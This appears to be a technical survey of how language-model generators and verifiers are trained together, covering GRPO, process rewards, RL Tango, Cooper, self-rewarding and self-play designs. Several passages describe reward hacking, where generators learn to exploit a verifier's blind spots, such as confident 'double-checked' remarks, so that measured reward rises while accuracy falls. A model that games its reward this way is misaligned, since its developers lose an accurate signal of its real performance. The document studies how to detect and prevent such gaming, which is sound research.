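# How generators and verifiers are trained together: separate models, one model in two roles, implicit verifiers, self-rewarding and self-play

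## Generators, verifiers and why the two are trained together

A generator is a language model that produces answers, and a verifier scores them. The verifier can be a second model, the same model given a different instruction, or a calculation based on the model's own probabilities. After training, the verifier can pick the best of several candidate answers. During training, its scores can serve as the reward used to update the generator, so what the generator learns depends on how good the scores are. The older practice is to train the verifier first and then keep it fixed. Co-training updates both the generator and the verifier, either during the same run or in alternating rounds.

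### How a score changes the generator

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine those probabilities, and training adjusts the parameters.

Reinforcement learning trains the generator using scores for its own answers. The model being trained, here the generator, is called the policy. In a policy-gradient update, the generator writes several answers and receives a score for each. For each answer, the software computes the small change in the parameters that would make that exact text more probable. It moves the parameters in that direction if the answer scored well and in the opposite direction if it scored badly, with larger moves for more extreme scores. The generator isn't given example answers to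 imitate, so training can favour good answers only once they appear among its own samples.

"Well" and "badly" need a yardstick. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses the other answers to the same question. The generator answers the question G times, and answer i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

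A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take the question 17 × 24 and five sampled answers: 408, 408, 398, 398, 398. The product is 408, so an answer key gives rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation about 0.49. Each 408 therefore has an advantage of about +1.22 and each 398 about −0.82, and the update makes the first kind of text more likely and the second less. Had only one of the five been right, its advantage would have been +2.0, so rare successes get a harder push. When all five answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing. (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which keeps the division defined in that case.)

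GRPO is based on an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates the expected reward with an extra network about as large as the generator. GRPO averages over the group instead, so it doesn't need that network. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves the memory needed for a set of model weights but requires many more samples per question. DeepSeekMath used 64 samples per question and scored them with a learned verifier. Training raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

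An answer key yields an outcome reward, one score for the whole answer, so every token in the answer shares the same advantage. Suppose each 398 came from the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58 and 340 + 58 = 398. The update makes the first line less likely even though it is correct. A process reward scores each step instead. DeepSeekMath describes a version that normalises the step scores across the whole group, then sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the answer. Say all five answers have three steps, and the verifier passes every step of the 408s but only the first step of the 398s. The faulty line 17 × 4 = 58 then gets an advantage of −2.45, the lowest in the answer, but the correct line before it still gets −1.63.

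Step scores take more work to obtain. People can label steps by hand, but this is slow. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes the usual substitute, which is to let a model continue from the step several times and count the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

Most recipes also penalize the generator for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The penalty matters most when the verifier is a learned model, because it keeps the generator's text close to the kind the verifier was trained on. Some recent work drops the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026),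 which scores its answers with a rule-based checker.

### When checking is easier than solving

Using a model to supervise itself makes sense only if it judges answers better than it produces them. The size of that advantage is the generation–verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f, reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

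where J is the average quality of the answers. In the running example the generator is right 40% of the time. If a verifier accepts both 408s and one of the 398s, two thirds of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is about 27 percentage points. A verifier that accepts answers at random has a gap of zero.

Sudoku is the standard example of a task that is easier to check than to solve. Solving a puzzle requires search, while checking a finished grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Song and colleagues tested language models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its attempts by its own judgment added 17 points. Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, because even a simple check requires a model that can carry it out.

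On 3,610 trivia questions, by contrast, the gap stayed under one point for every model, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can neither produce the answer nor recognise it. But *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that models trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, could confirm a fact before they could produce it. Current commercial models show the same gap on thinly covered facts, though it closes on densely covered ones. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, yet it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

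The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues measured whether a model can sort its own guesses, while Davidson and colleagues mostly measured whether it can judge a statement supplied by someone else. The falsehoods a model is least able to reject may be its own wrong guesses. The measurement by Song and colleagues is therefore more relevant to a verifier that has to score its own generator.

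Plain arithmetic has little asymmetry between solving and checking. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. The same is true of 17 × 24 without an answer key, since the obvious check is to multiply again. Wei also points out that preparation can create an asymmetry that the task lacks. Once someone has written down the correct answer, 408, checking each proposed answer takes almost no work.

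Evidence on harder mathematics is mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), the models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. But *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that frontier models missed critical errors in advanced proofs, and that skill at writing proofs did not reliably predict skill at checking them. Developers therefore have to measure the gap between generation and verification for their own model and task.

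### The verifier that stays fixed

The baseline that co-training aims to replace comes from OpenAI's work on GSM8K. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a generator briefly on about 7,500 problems and sampled 100 solutions to each. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, trained a separate verifier on those marks, and froze it. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

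This verifier only ranked finished solutions and was not used to train the generator. Even so, results improved only until the number of candidates reached about 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The more candidates there are, the more likely they are to include such a solution.

Reinforcement learning searches for those blind spots much more thoroughly, because it changes the generator to produce more of whatever scored well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. The usual verifier for chat assistants is a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Since human choices are expensive, Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models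 on its preferences and then optimised generators against the small ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, the "gold" score, rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained generator and its starting point, they could fit the gold score under reinforcement learning with

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α sets the early gain and β the rate at which the small model's errors eat into it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and past that point further training does harm. Larger reward models and more preference data both gave better gold scores. The KL penalty helped less than its popularity suggests. It worked like stopping early, and at any given distance from the start it bought no extra quality, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

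Reward hacking is a rise in measured reward while true quality stagnates or falls, and it can start easily. Suppose a learned verifier replaces the answer key for the five answers, and it has come to favour answers that end with a confident remark about having double-checked. It scores each 408 at 0.6, one 398 with such a remark at 0.9, and the other two answers at 0.1. The advantage is then about +0.45 for each correct answer and +1.40 for the wrong answer with the remark. Training now reinforces that wrong answer about three times as strongly as each correct one, so the next batch will contain more such remarks. The direction of the verifier's error matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained one generator against several deliberately degraded verifiers and found that training exploited over-generous scores.

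How far a generator can safely move depends on how much the verifier has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives and experimentally confirms that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Doubling the useful KL divergence therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. However, the proof assumes that the comparisons were chosen in advance, without information about which answers are good, so it does not cover co-training, where the verifier keeps receiving new comparisons from wherever the generator has moved.

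The other complaint against a frozen verifier is that it becomes stale, which can happen without any hacking. A verifier that learned from answers computing 17 × 24 by splitting 24 into 20 + 4 may misjudge a generator that now computes 17 × 25 − 17, even though the new method is also correct. When Song and colleagues paired a fixed verifier with stronger generators, the gap shrank, because a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. DeepSeekMath (2024) describes an iterative version of GRPO that allows for changes in the generator by retraining the reward model on its latest answers, mixed with 10% older data. More recent experiments suggest that this retraining is worthwhile. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), M and Karmakar found that true reward collapsed under a frozen verifier but was mostly preserved under a regularly refitted one. In image generation, *Self-Verifier Capture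 in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) found that a frozen verifier agreed less with outside judges as the generator changed.

### Where answer keys and unit tests run out

Some checkers don't change during training. An answer key always gives 408 a reward of 1 if that is the correct answer. Unit tests, which run code and compare its output with the expected output, are fixed too, and confident wording doesn't affect their result. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

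These checkers still make errors. In an example from V and colleagues, a simple rule may mark "120 minutes" wrong because the answer key has "2 hours". Checking against a key also passes any solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues noted of their own labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that when wrong answers are accepted, the generator can produce them more often, so that reward rises while correctness falls. Having a model write the missing tests is an imperfect fix, because model-written test suites tend to reject correct solutions that differ from the expected one, as *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports.

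Much of what people ask of language models has no answer key. M and Karmakar list proof-checking software, program execution and the rules of games as places where sound checking exists and takes few resources, and they name science, strategy, law and medicine among the fields where it does not. Mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose fall in between, because the argument itself is the product and checking a final answer settles little. Essays are harder to check, and Wei observes that checking every claim in one can take longer than writing it.

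On such tasks a learned verifier has to supply the reward, so both complaints apply fully. Using a stronger frozen verifier helps, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that on medical and scientific questions, a panel of reference judges did not confirm some of the gains that even the stronger verifier credited. Verifier size may not be the main constraint. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at grading proofs, but up to 25% less consistent when they graded the same proof again.

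Co-training instead updates the verifier along with the generator. *V1* (2026) does this with a single model on coding problems. At each training step, the model writes a batch of solutions, and unit tests score them to give the generator its reward. The verifier trains on pairs of the same solutions, using the test results to determine which is correct, so its training data always comes from the current generator. Without tests or an answer key, the verifier's new labels need another source, and its own judgments are a doubtful one. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, retraining the verifier on its own labels made its agreement with outside judges recover briefly and then decline again, with a lower peak each round.

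## The choices that distinguish one design from another

A co-training design combines two optimisation problems, one for each role. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a generator with weights θ answers question x with the text y, and V_φ(x, y) for the score that a verifier with weights φ gives that answer. The two problems are

generator: choose θ to maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π_θ

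verifier: choose φ to minimise E[loss(V_φ(x, y), z)]

Here E is an average over questions and answers, β sets the strength of the KL penalty, π_ref is the reference model, and z is the label that the verifier should predict. For right-or-wrong labels and scores between 0 and 1, a common loss is the cross-entropy, −z log V − (1 − z) log(1 − V). Giving a score of 0.9 to the wrong answer, 398, yields a loss of 2.30, while giving the same score to the correct answer, 408, yields a loss of 0.11. If the verifier learns by reinforcement learning, its loss is the negative of its reward.

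The generator's reward can mix two ingredients:

R(x, y) = (1 − λ) c(x, y) + λ V_φ(x, y)

where c is an outside check, such as an answer key, and λ is the verifier's share, from 0 to 1. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the case λ = 1 as the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where φ comes from human preferences. In co-training, every change in θ alters the answers the verifier trains on, and whenever λ is above zero, every change in φ alters the generator's reward. Designs differ in five choices about this pair of problems.

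### Separate, partly shared or identical weights

The generator and verifier have separate weights if an update for one role leaves the other role's outputs unchanged. *RL Tango* (2025) trains such a pair, alternating between the generator and the verifier. Two models that began as copies of the same model still count as separate, since they diverge at the first update. A frozen copy of the generator that judges answers from later versions of the generator is also a separate verifier.

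When the two roles share all their weights (θ = φ), only the instruction in the prompt determines which role the model plays. Training can then take one step on the sum of the two roles' losses. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) does this for a model that both poses questions and answers them, with a total loss of L_solver + α L_challenger, where α sets how much the question-writing role counts. If the second role is a verifier whose scores the generator depends on, an update to the shared weights can raise the measured reward by making the verifier more permissive, without improving the answers, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out.

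A generator and verifier can also share only some of their weights. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe a small verifier that applies a linear transformation to a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token. If training the verifier changes only this transformation, the generator stays the same, but updating the generator still shifts the verifier's scores.

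### Where the verifier's labels come from

The simplest option is to get labels from outside the model. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses a rule-based checker to compare the model's answers with reference solutions, then uses the results as labels to train the model to verify. For the five answers to 17 × 24 (two of 408 and three of 398), an answer key gives the labels 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

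A model can also make its own labels, most simply by a majority vote, which treats the most frequent answer as correct. Here that answer is 398, which is wrong, so the labels become 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. If these labels also served as GRPO rewards, each wrong answer would have an advantage of +0.82 and each right one −1.22, so training would push the generator towards the error. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains its verifier on pseudo-labels from such votes and uses the verifier to filter out majority answers that are wrong.

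The third source of labels is the other role's behaviour. *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (Saeed, Tse and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme for medical images, training a verifier to give 1 to an expert's outline of a tumour and 0 to anything the generator drew. In the arithmetic example, a generated 408 would be labelled 0 despite being correct, because the label records who wrote the answer. The scheme still needs the experts' outlines, so it combines outside labels with labels from behaviour.

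Even when labels come "from the model", people have usually contributed something. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that many self-trained verifiers still start from supervised training, or rely on prompts and judging formats that people wrote. The choice is therefore only about where the labels for new answers come from during training.

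### What form the judgment takes

Pan and colleagues distinguish verifiers that produce a score through an added output layer from those that use the language model's ordinary text prediction. The added layer turns the model's hidden state into a single number, with no explanation. Training this layer is also a different task from the next-token prediction the model was first trained on. According to Pan and colleagues, this mismatch can distort what the model learned earlier and make it less reliable on unfamiliar answers.

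A written judgment includes an explanation, but it is also a random sample. If a verifier accepts a given answer 70% of the time, scoring 1 when it accepts and 0 when it rejects, its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.46. Averaging eight independent judgments reduces that to about 0.16 but takes eight times as much compute. *Soft-SVeRL* averages repeated judgments to reduce this variation.

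Another option is to calculate the score from token probabilities. There are two ways to do this, and they are easy to confuse. One is to ask the model whether the answer is correct and read off how likely it is to reply "yes". Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the formula

score = exp(q_yes) / (exp(q_yes) + exp(q_no))

where q_yes and q_no are the model's raw scores for the two words. Raw scores of 2 and 0 yield 0.88. The model can write a critique first, in which case the design combines a written judgment with a calculated score.

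The other way is to skip the question and use the probability of the answer itself. The log-ratio reward is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π is the model that scores the answer. If π gives an answer of 408 three times the probability that the reference model does, the score is 1.10β. If it gives an answer of 398 half the reference probability, the score is −0.69β. The formula comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Pan and colleagues object that when π is the generator, the reward depends on the generator's own preferences, which may be poor.

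### Whether the scores reach the generator

In a closed loop, λ is above zero, so the generator learns partly from the verifier's scores. The scores do not have to be used as numerical rewards. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, as Yang and colleagues describe it, one model scores several of its own answers and then trains on a pair made of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This loop is also closed, because the scores determine which answer the training favours.

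When λ is zero, verification is a second training task, and its scores are used only at test time. In *V1*, for instance, the generator's reward comes only from unit tests. Training the verifier then has no effect on the generator if the two have separate weights, but it does if they share weights, because learning to check answers changes the same parameters that produce them. *Learning to Self-Verify* tested this by training a model only to verify, and found that it also got better at solving problems.

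### What each role is rewarded for

Most verifiers are rewarded for matching the label, and most generators for being right, so both can do well at once. For example, if the generator correctly answers 408 and the verifier accepts it, both receive a reward.

In a contest, one role's gain is the other's loss. Let J be the average score of the generator's answers minus the average score of a set of expert answers. The generator is trained to maximise J by producing answers that score like the experts', while the verifier is trained to minimise J by telling the two apart. Wang and colleagues' method, APO, sets up an alternating game of this kind between a reward model and a language model. The method is appealing because the verifier has to keep finding faults in the generator's current answers, without fresh human labels at every step.

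Many designs base one role's reward on the other's performance without making the two exact opponents. Suppose one role writes questions and is rewarded by the share of answers the solver gets wrong. If the solver gets three of five answers to 17 × 24 wrong, the question earns 0.6, but a question with no answer earns the maximum of 1. Yang and colleagues report that Absolute Zero, a system that sets its own programming tasks, instead rewards the task-writing role for tasks the solver can learn from.

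This differs from an ordinary closed loop, where the generator's reward depends on the verifier's score but neither role is rewarded or penalized for how well the other does its job.

### Five families and their overlapping names

The choices yield five families:

1. In a two-model design, the generator and the verifier share no weights, both continue to train, and the verifier's scores enter the generator's reward.
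2. In a two-role design on outside labels, one model, with its weights wholly or largely shared, both answers and judges, and outside labels train the judging role.
3. In an implicit-verifier design, the generator's reward is a quantity computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the answer's own tokens, without asking for a verdict.
4. In a self-rewarding design, the generator's reward comes from the model's own judgments of its answers, or from agreement among those answers, with no outside label for them.
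5. In a self-play design, at least one role's reward depends on how well another role performs its task.

These definitions can overlap because they describe different aspects of a design. "Dual-model" describes the weights, "self-rewarding" the source of the labels, and "self-play" the incentive. All three names would fit two separate models that compete with each other on labels they made themselves.

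The literature also uses "self-play" in conflicting ways. *KnowRL* (2025) applies it to any training in which a model generates both its inputs and its rewards, even without an opponent. *Search Self-play* (2025) requires that a model take different roles and that the rules of a game determine the outcome. Saeed and colleagues use the term for two copies of the generator competing for the verifier's higher score. Under the definition given earlier in this report, *KnowRL* is a self-rewarding design, because its reward is the consistency of the model's own repeated judgments.

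### How published surveys divide the field

Surveys of this literature classify systems according to their own subjects, and each leaves out some of the five choices. V and colleagues, who survey verification at test time, sort verifiers by the kind of supervision, the source of the data, and whether the output is a score or text. In their table, they describe *RL Tango* as training a generator and a verifier "in tandem", and RL^V as training jointly on verification and reinforcement learning objectives. They don't specify in either entry whether the roles share weights or whether the verifier's scores reach the generator. These details matter little at test time, but they determine how many models have to fit in memory during training and what the generator learns from.

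Wang and colleagues classify remedies for reward hacking by what they change. Their "co-evolution" group contains repeated rounds of DPO, self-rewarding models, single models that unify both roles, and adversarial games. They discuss the adversarial methods separately within the group, but it still mixes designs with very different label sources. They argue that outside preference data is a strict prerequisite, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one system, a unified model called URPO whose self-generated rewards did not produce a reliable verifier. *CoVerRL* used only pseudo-labels and reported reward accuracy above 90% in every role on a small Llama model. However, its method relies on answers that can be compared and counted, which open-ended requests don't provide. Grouping the two kinds of design together makes this difference hard to see.

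The survey by Zheng and colleagues sorts verifiers that score individual steps into discriminative, generative, implicit and "other" classes. The first two describe the form of the judgment, while "implicit" describes the training data and means that no one labelled the steps. Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method in which a model judges its own reasoning steps, therefore appears under both "generative" and "implicit". The implicit class also mixes methods that calculate scores from token probabilities with methods such as FreePRM, which trains a reward model on pseudo-labels derived from final answers.

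Pan and colleagues have trouble with the same boundary. They distinguish DPO's log-ratio from self-reward because it depends on a reference model, but then list a method that uses the log-ratio under self-reward. Both placements are defensible, since the ratio compares the model's own probabilities with those of a reference. The categories overlap because self-reward is defined by whose judgment supplies the reward and the log-ratio by how the reward is calculated.

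Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, sort designs by number of agents into single self-evolving models, pairs of agents that evolve together, and larger groups. But these "agents" are often roles of one model, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how many sets of weights a design must train. They place *SPELL* (2025) among the multi-agent systems, although it trains a single language model as questioner, responder and verifier. They also put Self-Questioning Language Models in the two-agent class, while *SPELL* describes that system as one model with several roles. The survey covers rewards based on majority votes or the model's confidence separately, under reward engineering, even when the training loop is otherwise the same.

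Yang and colleagues come closest to isolating the source of the labels. Their five-level ladder begins with a human judgment for every training example (L0) and moves to reusable evaluators built on human criteria (L1), then to rewards from the model's confidence, agreement among its answers, reference answers or the environment (L2). At L3 the tasks also change during training, and at L4 rewards, tasks and generator all develop together. They say the ladder classifies sources of supervision, not whole training pipelines, so *RL Tango* shares L1 with reward models that learn from a curated set of preference pairs. The ladder also separates designs by who supplies the questions, which the five choices leave out. Two designs can match on all five choices even if one trains on a fixed set of problems and the other keeps writing new ones.

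## Two separate models trained in turn

*RL Tango* trains two models with 7 billion parameters each, a generator that solves mathematics problems and a verifier that checks the solutions. The generator starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics. The verifier starts from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which is worse at mathematics, so the generator can't simply be learning from a stronger model's judgments. Before any reinforcement learning, the generator is trained to imitate solutions that a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote for 113,000 problems, with the steps marked separately, but the verifier gets no such preparation.

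### Three generator updates, then one for the verifier

Reinforcement learning uses 455,000 problems with known answers and repeats a cycle of three generator updates and one verifier update. The generator gets more updates because it improves more slowly. Before the first cycle, the verifier trains alone for 40 steps to learn the output format and become reasonably accurate before its judgments affect the generator's training.

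In a generator update, the generator writes five solutions to each question. The verifier comments on every step of each solution, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then judges the solution as a whole. Each solution receives an outcome reward and a step reward. The outcome reward is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The step reward is +1/K for each step the verifier passes and −1/K for each step it rejects, where K is the number of steps in that solution. If the verifier passes every step, the step rewards add up to 1 regardless of the solution's length, so the generator has no incentive to pad it.

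Each kind of reward becomes an advantage separately. For the outcome, this is the ordinary GRPO calculation, and for the steps it is the process version from *DeepSeekMath*, which adds up the normalised rewards from a token's own step onwards. The update uses a weighted mix:

A = (1 − α) A_outcome + α A_step

In the earlier example of five answers to 17 × 24, each answer has three steps. The verifier passes every step of the two 408s but only the first step of each 398. After normalisation, a passed step has a reward of +0.82 and a rejected step −1.22. Under GRPO, α starts at 0.1, so the three steps of a 398 get advantages of −0.90, −0.98 and −0.86. With the answer key alone, each step would get −0.82, so the verifier changes the update only slightly. α then decays exponentially to 0.001 to limit reward hacking late in training, so by the end the generator learns almost entirely from the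 answer key.

The step term matters most when all five answers are wrong, because plain GRPO learns nothing in that case. If the verifier finds one faulty step in some solutions and three in others, the generator can still learn to favour the solutions with fewer faulty steps. This may be why the method's relative gains are largest on hard competition problems.

For a verifier update, the generator writes one solution to each question and the verifier judges it five times. A judgment gets a reward of 1 if its final verdict agrees with the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for correct formatting. Nobody labels the individual steps, and the verifier gets no separate reward for how it marks them. Its step marks can improve only because it writes them before the final verdict, and careful marks more often lead to the right verdict.

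*RL Tango* prints a full example that shows how loose that link is. The problem is to count the integers n for which an expression with logarithms is a real number. The right answer is 901, and the generator answered 1,000. The verifier correctly rejected the solution, but its own count was 899, and it wrongly marked the inclusion of n = 1 as an error. A judgment like this still receives the full reward for correctness.

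### Why the verifier collapses to "incorrect"

Early in training the generator fails most problems, so most of the verifier's labels are "incorrect". If 32 of the 256 solutions in a batch are right, a verifier that rejects everything agrees with the answer key 224 times, or 87.5% of the time. It also has trouble leaving this state, because once all five judgments of a solution are "incorrect", they earn the same reward for correctness and GRPO has no difference to learn from. *RL Tango* reports that under the unmodified GRPO calculation the verifier quickly collapsed in this way. The collapse hurts the generator too, because the step marks no longer separate good steps from bad ones.

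To correct this, the software gives more weight to judgments of whichever kind of solution is rarer. It multiplies each judgment's advantage by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind. In the batch above, a judgment of a right solution gets √7, or about 2.65, times the weight of a judgment of a wrong one. This reduces the wrong solutions' share of the update from seven times that of the right solutions to 2.65 times, so some imbalance remains. A running average over batches keeps the factors from changing abruptly.

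The weighting has to come after normalisation. All five judgments in a group concern the same solution, so weighting their rewards earlier would multiply them all by the same constant, which GRPO would then divide out.

### What the trained pair achieved

After 200 generator steps, plain GRPO with the same starting model and data averaged 37.0% on five competition-level mathematics benchmarks. Adding the co-trained verifier raised the average to 46.1%. The gain was similar with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO (37.2% to 46.7%) and REINFORCE++ (37.1% to 46.9%). On four tests outside mathematics, covering logic, code, common sense and tables, the verifier raised the GRPO average from 57.6% to 61.1%.

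Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 81.4%, which is 34 more problems out of 500. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a US school competition, doubled from 10% to 20%, but this is weaker evidence because each model answered the 30 problems once, and the gain is three problems. The generator matched in 60 steps the accuracy that plain GRPO reached in 200, although this count leaves out the verifier's work. The generator also outscored PRIME, which updates a verifier that computes its scores from token probabilities.

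The generator kept its answer-key rewards throughout these experiments, so the results support using a trained verifier alongside an answer key. They don't show that the verifier could replace the key.

The verifier can also be tested alone. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on faulty and error-free solutions, so a verifier that rejects everything scores zero.

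| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained verifier (7B) | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (7B) | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct (72B) | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |

Skywork-PRM-7B, a dedicated step verifier, is clearly better than the co-trained verifier on the two easier sets and clearly worse on the two harder ones, so their averages are close. On the harder sets, the co-trained verifier, which was trained without step labels, also beats a model ten times its size.

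*RL Tango* used a toy task to test whether the generator and the verifier both need to keep learning. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a list, and a program could label every step. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters. The verifier improved at first and then stalled when the generator was frozen. When the verifier was frozen instead, the generator made no progress for about 20 steps, then began to improve as α shrank, but still finished below plain GRPO.

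So a bad verifier was worse than none. But the frozen verifier had received only a few dozen steps of supervised training, mainly to teach it the format, and was inaccurate from the start. The experiment doesn't show how well a good frozen verifier would do.

### Cooper and the static verifier

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) started with a much better verifier. It is a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters that takes the question, the reference answer and the generator's solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on 58,700 solutions for which the rule-based checker Math-Verify and a language model agreed on the label. On VerifyBench, a test of answer checking, it was right 89.4% of the time.

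Cooper trains a verifier, even though the verifier sees the reference answer, because fixed rules miss correct answers in unexpected formats. On the same test, 345 of the 360 answers that Math-Verify accepted were correct, a precision of 96%, but it found only 63% of the 549 correct answers. Cooper uses the rule where it is reliable, to pick training examples for the verifier, and uses the verifier's score as the generator's whole reward.

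Every training step updates both models. The generator writes 16 solutions per question and learns from the verifier's scores by GRPO. Then the software picks one solution that Math-Verify accepts, and an assistant model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify confirms that the new answer is wrong, the two texts become a training pair for the verifier, with the loss

loss = −log σ(V(right) − V(wrong))

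Here V is the verifier's raw score, and σ is the function that converts raw scores to the 0–1 range. The loss is 0.13 if the right solution's raw score is 2 higher than the wrong one's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

These pairs counter the kind of exploit described earlier, in which a verifier favours answers that end with a confident remark about double-checking. Suppose the generator answers 408 and adds such a remark. If the assistant changes the working and gives 398 as the result but keeps the remark, both texts contain it, so the verifier can lower its loss only by using the mathematics to tell them apart.

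Hong and colleagues compared this with a run in which the same verifier stayed fixed. The static run showed clear reward hacking. Around step 120, the generator's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward rose to nearly 1. In the results table, that model's final accuracy on MATH-500 is 29.7%, and its five benchmark scores average about 29% (the printed average of 38.91% doesn't match them). With the updated verifier, training rewards stayed around 0.5 and the same five benchmarks averaged 58.0%. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern, scoring 24.8% with the static verifier and 42.7% with Cooper.

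The verifier's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed within half a point of 89.7% during co-training. A verifier with almost the same score had collapsed when it was kept frozen, so the score did not predict the collapse. Hong and colleagues take the stable score as a sign that continual updates do not damage the verifier. It also suggests that the updates improved the verifier on texts unlike those in the test, such as the ones the generator had begun to write.

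Cooper gained little over the rule-based checker, however. Using Math-Verify alone as the reward gave 57.5% on the Qwen model, half a point less than Cooper, and 42.2% on the Llama model. Cooper needs reference answers and a rule to pick its training pairs, so the simpler method can be used wherever Cooper can. The experiment is strong evidence for updating a learned verifier, but weaker evidence for using one where a good rule exists.

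### Generative adversarial networks and their descendants

In both of these designs the verifier learns from an answer key. An older line of work trains it instead to tell the generator's output from real examples. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method for images. A generator G turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image x comes from the training data. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The two play for opposite stakes:

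min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

For a given generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of x under the real data and under the generator. When the generator reproduces the data exactly, D* is ½ everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

Goodfellow and colleagues described two difficulties that also arise with language models. The first is that early in training, the discriminator D rejects fakes so confidently that the generator gets almost no signal. If D gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, a small change in D's raw score moves log(1 − D) by only 0.01 times that change. They therefore trained the generator to maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D), which raises the factor to 0.99. The second difficulty is keeping the training of the two models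 balanced, because a generator that trains too long against an unchanged discriminator may produce the same few images over and over.

They alternated single updates. Later image systems gave the discriminator two or five updates for each generator update, according to *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020). *RL Tango* does the reverse and updates the generator more often than the verifier. The difference makes sense because a discriminator has to stay close to its best response, which shifts whenever the generator changes, while a verifier trained on an answer key learns a fixed definition of correctness, even though the solutions change.

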